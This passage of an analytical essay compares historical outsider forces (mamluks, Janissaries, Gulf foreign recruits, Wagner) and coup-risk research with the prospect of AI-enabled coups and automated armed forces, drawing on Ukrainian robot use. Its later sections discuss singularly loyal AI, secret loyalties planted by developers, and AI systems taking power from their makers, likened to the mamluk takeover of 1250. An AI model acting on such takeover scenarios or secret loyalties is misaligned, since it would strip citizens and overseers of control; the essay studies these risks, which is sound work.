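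The finding on uprisings is less robust than the one on coups. Without controls, the reduction is only 1.5 points and not statistically significant. Controlling for military spending roughly doubles it, because states that spent more on their forces had more uprisings. Comparing states with similar budgets is reasonable, but hiring foreigners may itself increase military spending, in which case holding spending constant could distort the result.

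Mehrl and Escribà-Folch also found that where legionnaires served, coup attempts were less likely to succeed and governments repressed mass protests more harshly. Both results fit their explanation. They report that most of their other checks point in the same direction, although in some the main results are no longer significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

### Did the foreigners make these regimes safer?

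The link between legionnaires and security does not prove that one caused the other, because rulers chose whether to recruit foreigners. A better test would compare each country with itself before and after it adopted such a policy, to remove the influence of anything permanent about the country. The authors did not do this in their models because governments seldom introduced or ended these policies, and the sample contains only about 30 adoptions in almost 4,000 country-years. The results therefore depend heavily on comparing different countries, and the states that employed foreigners may have been safer for other reasons.

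Hereditary monarchy, as in the Gulf, may explain some of the security that Mehrl and Escribà-Folch associate with foreign soldiers. Kokkonen and Sundell find that primogeniture, which makes the succession clear, also goes with a lower risk of deposition in today's remaining absolute monarchies. Oil money is another possible explanation. Mehrl and Escribà-Folch's listed controls include income and military rule, but not whether the state is a monarchy or how much it earns from oil.

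Strong rulers may also find it easier to recruit foreigners. The study's results support this, since the estimated chance of starting a legionnaire policy in a given year rises from 0.38 per cent under the least personal regimes to 1.63 per cent where one man dominates completely. The study controls for this, but its index may miss some of what makes a ruler secure. On the other hand, if rulers recruit foreigners because they fear a coup, as Grasmeder's account suggests some do, the true protective effect could be larger than the estimate.

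A follow-up study suggests one reason why a ruler might need to be secure before he starts recruiting foreigners. In *Foreign Legionnaires and Military Mutinies*, Escribà-Folch, Faulkner and Mehrl (2025) examine mutinies, in which soldiers revolt over their grievances without trying to seize power. Using data on democracies as well as autocracies from 1948 to 2015, they find that mutinies become more likely when a government begins to recruit foreigners. They think this is because local soldiers fear for their pay and promotion. Once foreigners have been recruited, wars are no longer associated with more mutinies, perhaps because the newcomers take over some of the dangerous or unpopular work. Two of the three authors also wrote the 2023 study, so this is not an independent replication.

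The yes-or-no measure also does not distinguish a state with 100 foreign recruits from one in which foreigners fill most of the ranks, or foreigners who guard the palace from those who cook for the army. Hanson and Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Noncitizen Soldiers*, stress that foreign recruits bring problems of loyalty and organisation that native soldiers do not. These problems could well grow with the number of foreigners, but Mehrl and Escribà-Folch's data cannot show whether they do.

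### How both studies could be right

The results probably differ because modern legionnaires usually supplement a national army, while mamluks were the core of theirs. In most modern states, foreigners who tried to seize power would have to defeat or win over a larger force of citizens. The foreigners make a coup by native officers harder but are not strong enough to carry one out themselves. In fifteenth-century Cairo, no native army could have stopped the mamluks. The chance that a revolt succeeds, p in the loyalty condition, was therefore much higher for a mamluk commander than it is for a Pakistani private in Bahrain. This explanation fits the cases, but neither study tests it, because neither measures what share of an army came from outside.

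The studies also compare outsider forces with different alternatives. Blaydes and Chaney compare sultans who had slave armies with kings who bargained with their lords. Mehrl and Escribà-Folch compare autocrats who employ foreigners with other autocrats, many of whom depend on national armies that can stage coups. Foreign soldiers could therefore make a ruler safer than an unchecked national army would, but still leave him less secure than a king whose nobles had reason to support him.

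The difference in timescale may also matter. The modern study estimates the risk of a coup in a single year, while the medieval one follows institutions over eight centuries. Recruiting outsiders might reduce a ruler's risk of a coup this year but also let his successors avoid the bargains that would have made them safer. Al-Mu'tasim's guard served at Samarra for about 25 years before its officers murdered a caliph.

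The two studies largely agree on the position of subjects. Blaydes and Chaney argue that slave armies deprived local notables of bargaining power. Mehrl and Escribà-Folch think legionnaires prevent uprisings by making people expect violence, and their finding of harsher repression supports this. If they are right, fewer uprisings do not show that subjects are content, because subjects may have the same complaints as before and less chance of forcing the ruler to listen.

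## When such forces turned on their rulers

Statistics on coups and uprisings don't cover much of how outsider forces behaved toward their rulers, from strikes over pay to decades of quiet service. The table compares the eight cases. Carthage and the Army of Flanders count as one case but have separate rows because their pay disputes ended differently.

| Force | Recruits | Source of pay | Who controlled recruitment | Share of the ruler's forces | Ties to the governed | Outcome |
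|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasid guard, 833–870 | Turks, many of them slaves | Taxes, in cash | The caliph | The core, beside other corps | Few | Chose and killed caliphs |
| Mamluks of Egypt, 1250–1517 | Boys from the steppe and the Caucasus | Land grants, later more wages | Sultans and amirs, mostly mamluks themselves | The core | Few, except through their sons | Seized the state |
| Janissaries, 1589–1826 | Christian boys, later Muslim townsmen | The treasury, and their own trades | The sultan, then increasingly officers and families | The main infantry in the capital | Strong by the eighteenth century | Deposed sultans; Mahmud II destroyed them |
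| Carthage's army, 241–237 BC | Libyan subjects and foreigners | The state, largely from Libyan taxes | The state | Nearly all of it | Strong for Libyans, few for the rest | Struck for pay, then joined a revolt |
| Army of Flanders, 1567–1607 | Spaniards, Italians, Germans, Walloons and others | Castile, loans and local taxes | The crown and its captains | The main army in the Netherlands | Few, except for Walloons | Struck for pay more than 45 times |
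| Swiss in France, 1789–1792 | Men from the cantons | The French crown | Cantons and a few families | Small | Few | One regiment mutinied; the Guards fought to the end |
| British Indian Army, 1857–1947 | Men of Oudh and Bihar, later Punjabis and Gurkhas | Indian taxes | British officers, often through serving soldiers | Five-sixths in 1857, about two-thirds later | Strong at home, often few where they policed | Mass revolt in 1857, then mostly loyal |
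| Gulf foreign recruits | Pakistanis, Baluch, Yemenis, Sudanese and others | Mainly oil and gas | Governments, with help from serving soldiers in Bahrain | From very few to most of the ranks | Few, except for settled Baluch | Loyal in 2011; small pay protests |
| Wagner, 2018–2023 | Mostly Russians, many of them convicts | The Russian state; gold in Africa | Prigozhin | A minority in Russia, a small elite force in Africa | Many in Russia, few in Africa | Guarded an African president; mutinied in Russia |

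### Six outcomes

Only the mamluks of Egypt seized the state, by making their own officers sultans. France had first recruited many Alawites as soldiers, and Alawite officers later took power in Syria, but this was years after France had left.

More often, soldiers chose a ruler from an established family. The Turks did this at Samarra, as did the Janissaries in Istanbul, and the mutineers of 1857 crowned a young king at Lucknow.

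Soldiers who strike for pay leave the ruler in place, as the mutineers in Flanders did. Soldiers who refuse to fire, like the Garhwalis at Peshawar, may want only to be left out of the conflict. Others change sides, like the Libyans in Carthage's army or the Indian prisoners who joined the Indian National Army. Some stay loyal, whether their ruler falls, like Louis XVI, or survives, like the king of Bahrain.

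Soldiers can strike with only a shared grievance, but to replace a ruler they also need access to the palace and a candidate whom other people will accept. A dispute over pay can also grow into a wider revolt, as it did when Carthage's unpaid soldiers joined forces with subjects rebelling against taxes.

Some cases fit none of the six outcomes. Prigozhin wanted to remove two of Putin's subordinates, much as the Janissaries had often demanded the dismissal of ministers. Africa Corps left Kidal and the Bernese regiment left France, but neither departure was a mutiny, because each force answered to its home government.

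### Why betrayals are easier to find than loyalty

Most of these forces are famous because they revolted, so outsider soldiers look more dangerous than they usually were. Al-Tabari, for example, had more to write about in the nine years when the Turks at Samarra were removing caliphs than in the 25 quieter years before.

The same bias can distort explanations of why forces revolt. Chroniclers record a purge that provokes a mutiny, but may ignore one that the soldiers accept. Historians therefore need to check each explanation against forces that faced the same conditions and did not revolt. The absence of a revolt does not prove loyalty either, since some forces, such as the Emirati battalion of Colombians, may never have received an order that tested them.

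### Five explanations

Unpaid wages explain strikes better than coups. They explain the revolt against Carthage, most of the mutinies in Flanders, the riots of 863 and 869 at Samarra, and the looting in Cairo in 1434. But when al-Mutawakkil was murdered in 861 and Turanshah in 1250, officers were more worried about their positions than their wages. The Janissaries who killed Osman II in 1622 feared a rival army, and the Russian state was paying Wagner's men generously when they mutinied. Some Spanish units also stayed loyal while the king owed them a great deal.

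A contested succession gives soldiers someone to put in the ruler's place, but they still need a reason to replace him. At Samarra, al-Mutawakkil had quarrelled with his heir, and in fifteenth-century Cairo, army commanders displaced one sultan's son after another. The Janissaries could usually find another Ottoman prince, and Mahmud II kept his throne in 1808 when no other prince was left. But soldiers also mutinied in Carthage and Flanders, where nobody was disputing a throne, and the mutineers at Meerut in 1857 rebelled before they went to Delhi to find a king. Gulf rulers have lost their thrones to relatives, though the foreign rank and file did not choose the winners.

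Such forces often rebelled because their rulers threatened to disband or purge them. Al-Mutawakkil, Turanshah and Berke Khan all moved against their commanders' positions and lost their thrones, and two of them were killed. The Janissaries revolted over rival or reformed armies in 1622, 1807, 1808 and 1826, and Prigozhin marched two weeks after the Defence Ministry ordered his men to sign its contracts. This explanation fits more of the attacks on rulers and their ministers than any of the others, but such moves did not always lead to revolt. Al-Mutawakkil had one of his greatest commanders arrested in 849 and lived for another twelve years. The British disbanded many southern Indian regiments without provoking a general mutiny, and Bahrain deported its protesting recruits. Rulers also tend to purge soldiers they already distrust, so an older quarrel may have caused both the purge and the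 revolt.

Soldiers may find it hard to believe a ruler who promises not to disband them. Daron Acemoglu, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni made a similar argument about new democracies, which no longer need a large army for repression and cannot credibly promise to keep paying for one. McMahon and Slantchev object that a government cannot dismiss an army overnight, and that the continuing danger of a coup gives it good reason to keep its promise. That reason lasts only while the soldiers can threaten a coup. Mahmud II waited almost eighteen years, until he had enough gunners and allies to destroy the Janissaries.

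A force that controls its own recruitment can keep power more easily, but this does not explain why it first rebels. Among the forces that turned on their rulers, the mamluks after 1250, the later Janissaries and Wagner recruited their own men, as did the Bengal Army to some extent, since its soldiers brought in their relatives. But al-Mu'tasim and al-Salih Ayyub chose their guards themselves, and officers of each guard later murdered the founder's son. Baluch soldiers in Bahrain recruit one another and have stayed loyal. Most of the Swiss also stayed loyal, although Swiss families and cantons supplied the men. Self-recruitment did help the mamluks keep power, because once they were buying their own successors, a sultan could not change the army by waiting for its members to retire.

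The lack of a rival force is an explanation that fits Egypt in 1250 especially well, and also Carthage, which had to raise a new army before it could fight the old one. Britain kept many more European troops in India after 1857 and never faced another revolt on that scale. According to De Bruin's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*, coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who keep presidential guards or militarised police outside the army's command. But a rival force helps only if it is willing to fight and the ruler uses it. Selim III abolished his New Order troops in 1807 instead of using them, and several Russian security forces let Wagner's column pass. Creating a rival force can also provoke the revolt it is meant to prevent, as it did for Osman II. The rulers in most danger were those who threatened their guard before they had other troops ready to fight it.

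The number of rivals may matter too. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) describes a model in which any coalition of factions can eliminate the rest if it is stronger, but its members cannot promise to spare one another afterwards. With two factions, the stronger destroys the weaker. Three factions with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 can coexist, because the two weaker ones could defeat the strongest, but the weakest refuses to help since it would be next. If a fourth faction with a strength of 10 is added, the other three combine to remove it. The model describes members of a ruling coalition, but it suggests that a ruler might be safer with several evenly matched forces than with one dominant guard and a weak competitor.

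### When the guardianship dilemma holds

McMahon and Slantchev reduce the dilemma to a ruler, a general and a threat from outside the government, which could be a foreign army or domestic rebels. The ruler picks the general and decides how many troops to give him. The general then either stays loyal or attempts a coup, and whoever is left in charge has to face the threat. Ruling is worth 1 to the general, and death or prison is worth 0. With its terms rearranged, their condition for him to stay loyal is

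s(k − b) ≤ c

where s is the chance that his army defeats the outside threat, k the chance that a coup succeeds, b the value to him of serving the ruler, and c the cost of attempting a coup. The general gains k − b by rebelling, but only if he survives the threat, so he has to multiply that gain by s. Each chance of winning equals the army's strength divided by the combined strength of the two sides.

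Let b be 0.25 and c be 0.30, as in McMahon and Slantchev's graphs, and let the general's army be four times as strong as the ruler's guard. A coup then has an 80 per cent chance of success. If the outside threat is as strong as the guard, s is also 0.8 and the left-hand side is 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44. This is more than c, so the general rebels. If the threat is as strong as the army, s falls to 0.5 and the left-hand side to 0.275, so he stays loyal.

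In the model, coups happen only when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who knew that the threat was small would keep the army to about 2.2 times the strength of his guard, and the general would not rebel. A ruler who expects the large threat but meets the small one has given his general enough troops to tempt him to rebel. If the ruler makes the opposite mistake, his army stays loyal but has only a 35 per cent chance of winning.

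This helps explain the timing of two murders in Egypt. Mamluk officers killed Turanshah in 1250 soon after defeating the French, and Qutuz in 1260 on the way home from defeating the Mongols. In each case the army was strong and the immediate danger had receded. McMahon and Slantchev's model ends when the army faces the threat, but they note that the threat's sudden disappearance could put a ruler in grave danger.

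Other cases fit the model less well. Qutuz had himself used the Mongol threat to justify taking the throne, and Wagner mutinied in the middle of a war. The model also assumes that the ruler controls the army's resources, which was hardly true of a sultan whose amirs held the land. It also omits Paine's suggestion that soldiers may abandon a ruler by declining to fight an uprising.

In the model, a ruler does best to choose commanders from a privileged group, because a high b gives them less to gain from a coup and lets him trust them with more troops. This is a reason to favour a minority or reward foreigners well, but not to appoint incompetent men, since a ruler can get the same security more cheaply by giving a good general fewer troops. McMahon and Slantchev found that 19 of the 27 senior Iraqi commanders of 1987–88 kept their posts or won promotion after the war with Iran, although Saddam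 Hussein then had less need of their skills. This evidence is suggestive but covers only about two years in one country.

### How repression gives soldiers leverage

A ruler who relies on soldiers to control his subjects gives those soldiers a means of controlling him. Svolik (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, points out that police can handle everyday repression, but only an army has the men and equipment to suppress tens of thousands of protesters. Soldiers who know that the ruler needs them for this can demand more money, autonomy or influence. Svolik quotes the philosopher David Hume, who wrote in 1741 that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like "brute beasts" but had to lead his mamluks "like men, by their opinion".

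Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, assumes that a dictator has to choose how far to rely on the army, and that neither side wants an open coup if it can get its way by bargaining. A ruler who faces little unrest, or accepts the risk of it, can keep his army weak and out of politics, as Tunisia's presidents did before 2011. If the danger from the population is extreme, he has to give the soldiers whatever they want, so they do not need a coup. In Cuba in 1936, the president vetoed a bill that the army wanted, and Congress removed him at the request of the army's chief of staff, Fulgencio Batista. Between these extremes, the soldiers threaten to intervene, the government tests whether they mean it, and sometimes one side goes too far and the army intervenes. Svolik predicts that military intervention is most likely when the threat from the masses is intermediate, and reports that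 data on many countries support this.

A lack of coups may therefore mean that the soldiers already have what they want. Al-Musta'in, the caliph whom a poet described as caged between two commanders, was insecure even in the months when nobody tried to depose him. Foreign soldiers gain this kind of leverage as easily as native ones if the ruler cannot control his subjects without them. Bahrain's foreign recruits have less of it because the government can replace them and call on Saudi Arabia. *Preventive Repression*, by Dragu and Przeworski, models a related problem in which the agents who stop opponents from organising can use their position to gain political influence over the ruler.

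Svolik argues that coups can occur because soldiers are unsure whether the ruler is keeping his side of the bargain. McMahon and Slantchev doubt this, since soldiers can usually see large decisions such as the military budget. But the Janissaries' suspicion that Osman II's pilgrimage was a recruiting trip is an example of the uncertainty Svolik describes.

### Ties to the governed

Soldiers who were isolated from the ruler's subjects were readier to fire on them. The Swiss fought at the Tuileries after many National Guards had left, Dyer's Gurkhas and Baluchis obeyed him at Amritsar, and foreign police helped suppress the Bahraini uprising. But the Garhwalis refused duty against a crowd with whom they had no family ties, and many of Muhammad Ali's peasant conscripts helped crush a peasant revolt. Orders, discipline and fear of punishment clearly mattered as well.

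Isolation from the population did much less to make soldiers obey the ruler in other matters. The Turks at Samarra and the mamluks in Cairo were more isolated than most of the other forces, and they removed more rulers. They usually did so to protect their own ranks, estates and pay, and the rulers' subjects gained no say in choosing the replacement.

Svolik argued in 2012 that officers from Syria's Alawite minority had reason to fight hard for the Assads, because all Alawites might fall with the regime. They fought hard for years, but much of the army gave way within two weeks when rebels advanced in late 2024. Mehrl and Escribà-Folch review research that found ethnically divided forces were more likely both to use violence against mass protests and to split or defect.

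When soldiers had closer ties to the population, their mutinies could also advance popular demands. The Janissary revolts of 1703 and 1730 brought the court back to Istanbul and led the government to cancel some taxes. Carthage's Libyan soldiers gave overtaxed towns an army, and in Egypt Urabi's troops demanded a parliament. These soldiers also had their own interests, and only people connected to them could expect much help.

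Research on conscripts, which Mehrl and Escribà-Folch also review, supports the same conclusion. Cebul and Grewal found that nonviolent campaigns were more likely in countries with conscript armies, perhaps because protesters expected conscripts not to shoot. Vasquez and Powell found that coups by conscript armies were more likely to lead to democracy. The evidence on whether conscription makes coups more frequent is mixed. Historical research links conscription to extensions of the vote during wars, when governments most needed their subjects to fight.

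## What automated forces would change

Every ruler in these cases needed people willing to use force for him, even if many of them were foreigners. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need. They expect AI systems to become able to do everything a soldier or an official does, and fear that a ruler could obtain systems that obey him alone, regardless of the law or other officials' orders. They call this singular loyalty. Foreign soldiers may care little about the governed, but they still have their own interests, which a singularly loyal machine would not have.

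The argument concerns machines that do not yet exist and would require AI far more capable than it was in 2025. Many researchers and company leaders reportedly consider such AI plausible within five or ten years.

### From replacing soldiers to keeping power

The process would begin when an army replaces soldiers with autonomous machines. Tom Davidson and his co-authors expect generals to be cautious about this, but think a war or an arms race could push them to hurry. Somebody then has to decide whose orders the machines follow. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to ask that the machines obey him. In one scenario, developers train robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority, and the robots carry out some of his illegal orders.

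It may be hard to field automated forces that would refuse to take part in a coup. Today's military systems follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. An autonomous machine that guarded against coups would sometimes have to refuse an order that its commander insisted was legal, and armies may not want to buy one.

A ruler with obedient machines could use them to shut down the legislature or stay in office after losing an election. He would not need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other troops did not intervene. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Tom Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argued that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so plotters try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. If the whole force were automated, Davidson thinks it might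 be enough for one machine in ten to obey the ruler, provided the other nine were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

The ruler would also need to withstand strikes and civil disobedience to keep power. Tom Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that returned power to a more democratic government because discontent was widespread. If AI could do the strikers' jobs, the ruler could ignore them and eventually also replace the allies who had helped him.

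This last step requires much more advanced technology than the coup does. A few hundred armed machines might close a parliament, but running a country without its workers would take an automated economy. A ruler who seized power might then find that his machines could break up a strike but not keep the power stations running.

### Soldiers' ties and machines' needs

A machine loyal only to the ruler would not choose between serving and revolting, so the ruler would need loyalty only from the people who supply, repair and command the machines.

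| What influenced soldiers | Its effect in human forces | What takes its place |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Unpaid men struck, looted or joined revolts | Energy, ammunition, spare parts and repairs |
| Families | Soldiers had relatives to protect and provide for | Nothing in the machine, though its crew have families |
| Sympathy with crowds | Some soldiers refused to fire | Software limits on whom the machine may attack |
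| Ambition for office | Commanders took the throne or chose who sat on it | Rivalry over command credentials, the codes that authorise orders |
| Comradeship | Men who had trained together could plot together | Shared software, updates and networks |
| Heirs | Soldiers enrolled their sons or diverted land to them | Replacement machines, with no children to provide for |

Software limits on autonomous weapons are a weak substitute for soldiers' sympathy with the people, because whoever controls the updates can remove the limits. Forethought's report suggests a rule that autonomous weapons may not fire on citizens within their own country, which would leave human soldiers to suppress any rebellion. As long as the ruler could not rewrite that rule, the soldiers' possible refusal would again be a check on the ruler's power.

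An officer with command credentials might try to seize power, even though the machines would have no ambition to rule. The same report recommends dividing command by giving each officer control of a small group of machines or by requiring several people to approve an order. Dividing command would protect the public from the ruler, but it would also give the officers some of the bargaining power that Egypt's amirs had. A ruler who wanted to avoid sharing power would keep the credentials himself, and would then depend on the technicians who ran the system that checked them.

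Credentials for controlling an automated force could also change how power passes from one ruler to the next. A mamluk sultan could not pass his soldiers' loyalty to his son intact, but a ruler with an automated force could pass on full control of it. But an heir who already had the credentials could use them to seize power early. Heirs can do this without automated forces, as in Qatar in 1995, when a son deposed his father.

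### When the upkeep stops

Machines stop working without upkeep, whereas unpaid soldiers can turn their weapons on the ruler who owes them. People who withhold upkeep can therefore disarm a ruler without gaining an army. When Carthage's unpaid soldiers revolted, Libyan towns joined them, but machines without power or parts would have been no use to those towns.

How quickly a refusal works depends on what people withhold. In 2025 a Ukrainian unit held a front-line position for 45 days with one armed robot. But the robot needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, according to Kirichenko (2026) in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*. If the people who did this work had refused, the robot would have been useless within days.

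Withholding spare parts would take much longer to work. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 machines, needs 400 to hold his capital, and loses a tenth of his working machines each month once the parts run out. He would have 430 after eight months and fall below 400 in the ninth. If he had stored enough parts for six months, his opponents would have to keep up the embargo for about fifteen. Unpaid soldiers could take just as long to mutiny, as they did in Antwerp's citadel.

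A supplier could quickly disable machines that needed regular updates or a renewed licence to keep working. A ruler who foresaw this would try to buy machines that ran without the supplier's permission, but he might then miss software fixes.

Technicians probably have the most leverage at present, because robots need so much attention. Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* describes a Ukrainian crew that spends hours charging scarce batteries while requests for deliveries pile up. When a robot gets stuck or loses power, soldiers may have to walk several kilometres under drone attack to recover it. A platoon commander quoted in UNIAN's *Не нові дрони, а сервіс* (2026) said his unit had received 40 to 50 models of robot, only one of which was ready to use on delivery.

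Ukraine has many suppliers of war robots, which limits what any one of them could demand. BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (2026) counts about 550 models from 270 domestic manufacturers, often with incompatible parts. Commanders want standard components to make repairs easier, but standardisation could leave an army dependent on fewer companies. A ruler worried about his own technicians could hire foreign ones, as other rulers hired foreign soldiers, but he would then have to keep the foreigners loyal.

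Taxpayers would have the slowest and perhaps the weakest leverage. A Ukrainian ground robot with a heavy machine gun costs about $50,000, according to TechRadar's *'UGVs are the new future of warfare'*. At that price, the $529 million contract for Abu Dhabi's secret battalion of 800 foreigners would have paid for more than 10,000 robots. This comparison leaves out crews and repairs, and the robots could not do most of what the battalion was for. But a cheaper force would need less tax revenue, and according to Forethought's report, governments might also come to rely on taxes on AI companies, as Gulf rulers rely on oil.

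### Robots and their crews in Ukraine

Ukraine has gone further than most countries in replacing soldiers with machines, largely because it is short of soldiers. In January 2026 its defence minister said that about 200,000 troops were absent without leave and some 2 million men were evading mobilisation. Livingstone (2026) reports in *'We don't have infantry'* that in some sectors no more than twelve fighters hold five to ten kilometres of front, while drones, ground robots, sensors and mines cover the gaps.

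Ukraine's use of ground robots has grown quickly. West Point's Modern War Institute puts deliveries to front-line units at 2,000 in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025, and the government ordered another 25,000 in the first half of 2026. Monthly missions rose from 7,511 in January 2026 to 31,398 in October, according to Defence Ministry figures in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026).

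Most of these missions carried supplies. In *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, Bidochko (2026) finds that about 95 per cent of one leading brigade's robot tasks involved logistics or evacuation, and only 2 per cent were combat. She concludes that the robots mainly take over labour and do little to make the army more lethal.

The armed robots have had mixed results. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands a strike unit, says in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026) that two explosive robots could destroy a dugout, a job that might otherwise take eight people. But an officer cited by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions four out of five robots never reach their destination. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an attack that Russian drones defeated.

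These robots still need people to control them. According to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), operators drive most of them remotely and need a constant link, which jamming, weather or terrain can break. Some robots can pick out targets, but few can find their own way across a battlefield. In its job advertisement *UGV Operator*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defense expects recruits to prepare the vehicle, monitor its condition and coordinate with a crew.

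There is no reliable figure for how many people each robot requires. An engineer told UNITED24 Media that one robot can carry a load that would otherwise take up to ten soldiers, but this does not count the people who operate and repair it. According to RAND's commentary, remotely operated robots do not drastically reduce the number of personnel an army needs. Livingstone's article describes robots replacing infantry in many places. Both can be right, because the robots move people away from the front without removing them from the army.

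An army that loses its robots can also have to send soldiers back to the front. Ukraine claims that it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 and forced Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. The claim may be inflated, because the Ukrainian General Staff counted only 3,213 since 2022 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*).

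### Controlling a population

A robot that can blow up a dugout helps an army destroy an enemy's soldiers and equipment, but it does not do the work of controlling a ruler's own subjects. He usually wants them alive, working and paying taxes, so he needs patrols to keep order, police who can arrest and question particular people, and informers who know what their neighbours are planning.

China has put many robots on its streets, so far mostly as assistants. Hangzhou's police introduced a team of traffic robots on 1 May 2026. According to police figures in LaPresse's *Cina, i robot vigili urbani diventano sempre più "intelligenti"* (2026), the robots have discouraged more than 230,000 traffic violations and cut the pressure on officers at main junctions by 30 to 50 per cent at busy times. The police were assessing their own project, and the figures do not show that any officers lost their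 jobs. In a Shanghai trial, a drone spotted a trader breaking the rules and a humanoid robot explained the rules to the trader, while human officers judged the case and enforced the law (Global Times' *Shanghai launches first human-robot collaborative urban management enforcement pilot program* (2026)).

A humanoid called Fuxi is closer to riot control. The state arms company NORINCO, which makes it, showed it with shields and batons in Beijing in August 2026. Minfin's *Китай випробовує гуманоїдних роботів для патрулювання та протидії масовим заворушенням* (2026), citing the Japanese agency Kyodo News, reports that the robot can push people back with a shield and that developers based its movements on those of armed police. It is still in trials and is meant to serve beside armed police. Nothing in the demonstrations suggests that it decides for itself when to use force.

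An operator can also control Fuxi remotely, with the robot copying the operator's movements in real time (Global Times' *NORINCO to debut Fuxi special-purpose humanoid robot* (2026)). This would do little to reduce the number of police officers needed, since each robot would need its own operator. But the crowd could not reach the operator, who might never hear its appeals.

Remote weapons could matter for repression well before machines can replace the police. Dyer needed only fifty riflemen and about ten minutes to carry out the Amritsar massacre in 1919. A few operators with armed drones could attack a crowd from another city, and a commander could replace anyone who refused. He could also keep the operators apart to stop them from discussing the order, as the Garhwali soldiers at Peshawar had. The operators could even be foreigners who never entered the country. Elke Schwarz, an expert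 on military technology quoted by TechRadar, warns that distance may make people more willing to use force. However, operators who watch their victims on a screen might still refuse.

Dispersing a crowd does not end a protest movement. After Bahrain's forces cleared the Pearl Roundabout in 2011, they spent months making arrests and dealing with smaller protests. Governments often lack the staff to use all the powers they already have, according to Forethought's report. AI could take over some of the surveillance by searching messages and recognising faces, but the police would still need informers to find out what people say in private, and officers to make arrests.

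### Partial replacement and resistance from soldiers

Machines may supplement human forces for a long time rather than replace them. Ukraine still needs infantry to clear trenches and buildings. Even the commander of its Third Army Corps, who is enthusiastic about robots, expects them to take over at most a third of forward infantry roles, according to KATC's *Ukraine's ground robots now running 9,000 missions a month* (2026).

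Tom Davidson and his co-authors can reply that a coup needs only part of an army. This explains how a ruler might seize power better than it explains how he would govern afterwards. A small automated guard could protect his palace from other troops, but human police would still have to do most of the daily work of controlling the population.

Even partial automation could weaken a ruler's subjects. If one operator could do the work of ten guards, a ruler who had needed 10,000 willing men would need 1,000. He could choose them more carefully and pay them better. Each operator would also be harder to replace and could demand more, so some of the bargaining power that subjects lost would pass to the operators.

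Soldiers may also resist machines that threaten their jobs. In Ukraine, some soldiers at first mocked the slow ground robots, but attitudes changed once Russian drones made supply runs deadly. "Now everyone wants a UGV [unmanned ground vehicle]", a manufacturer told Ukrainska Pravda (2026). Those soldiers kept their places in the army and were more likely to survive, whereas a palace guard whose rank and privileges depend on being needed would have much more to lose.

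The Janissaries fought rival armies because they feared being replaced, and the same fear may explain why mutinies become more likely when governments begin to recruit foreigners. A ruler could try to avoid alarming his guards by giving machines one task at a time, starting with supply and sentry duty, much as Mahmud II presented his new unit in 1826 as only a reform of the Janissary corps. The ruler would be in most danger when his soldiers realised that the machines were going to replace them but could still defeat the machines.

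## How automated forces could fail or turn on their rulers

A ruler could lose control of an automated guard, even though he would not have to worry about its wages or ambitions. Reed and Khan's *al-Mamluk Takeover* (2025) compares the mamluk coup of 1250 with the possibility of AI systems one day taking power from the people who built them. The essay treats "alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, as a new name for the old problem of getting a servant to act in his master's interest.

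Reed and Khan treat the mamluks' schooling and rewards as a way to train loyalty, and the bar on their sons and the return of their land to the state as safeguards against lasting power. The mamluks served well until al-Salih died and his heir threatened the senior men's positions. After taking power, they bought and trained their own successors, which Reed and Khan compare to an AI system that can copy and adapt itself without human help. Reed and Khan conclude that loyalty at the start does not guarantee loyalty later, and that a takeover does not require superhuman intelligence, because the mamluks only had to be better at their jobs than anyone else and act together in a crisis.

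The essay is partly a joke, and a footnote warns against concluding that using AI agents is like owning slave soldiers. But its main point is sound, since careful training did not stop the mamluks from overthrowing the dynasty that had raised them. It is less convincing in describing them as quietly gathering power before they struck. The murder of Turanshah looks more like a response to his threats than the end of a long plan. The training had also worked to some extent, because al-Salih's men stayed loyal to him until he died, though not to Turanshah, his son.

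The analogy is weakest on motives. The mamluks wanted rank, income and safety, as most people do, so others could bargain with them. In 1260 the men who had helped to kill Qutuz accepted Baybars as sultan once he had recognised their privileges. An AI system with unintended aims might not want anything a ruler could offer. The mamluks were also few. Al-Salih's guard began with about a thousand men, each of whom took years to train, and they needed peasants to feed them and scholars to endorse their rule. According to an estimate in Forethought's report, by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system, if it used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. Unlike a sultan with his mamluks, however, a developer can test a system thousands of times, read records of its reasoning and go back to an earlier version.

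### Four ways to lose command

A ruler could lose control of his machines to the company that built them, an intruder, his own staff, or the AI systems themselves.

| Who ends up in command | Nearest precedent | How the precedent differs |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, through a secret loyalty | Prigozhin, whose men obeyed him while the state paid them | Everyone knew whose men they were |
| An intruder who breaks into the system | None for soldiers; the crowd that looted the palace armoury at Samarra in 862 comes closest | Stolen weapons still needed people to use them |
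| Technicians or officers who already have access | The Turkish commanders at Samarra | They had to keep their own troops willing |
| AI systems with aims that nobody gave them | None; the mamluks of 1250 are an imperfect comparison | The mamluks had ordinary human motives |

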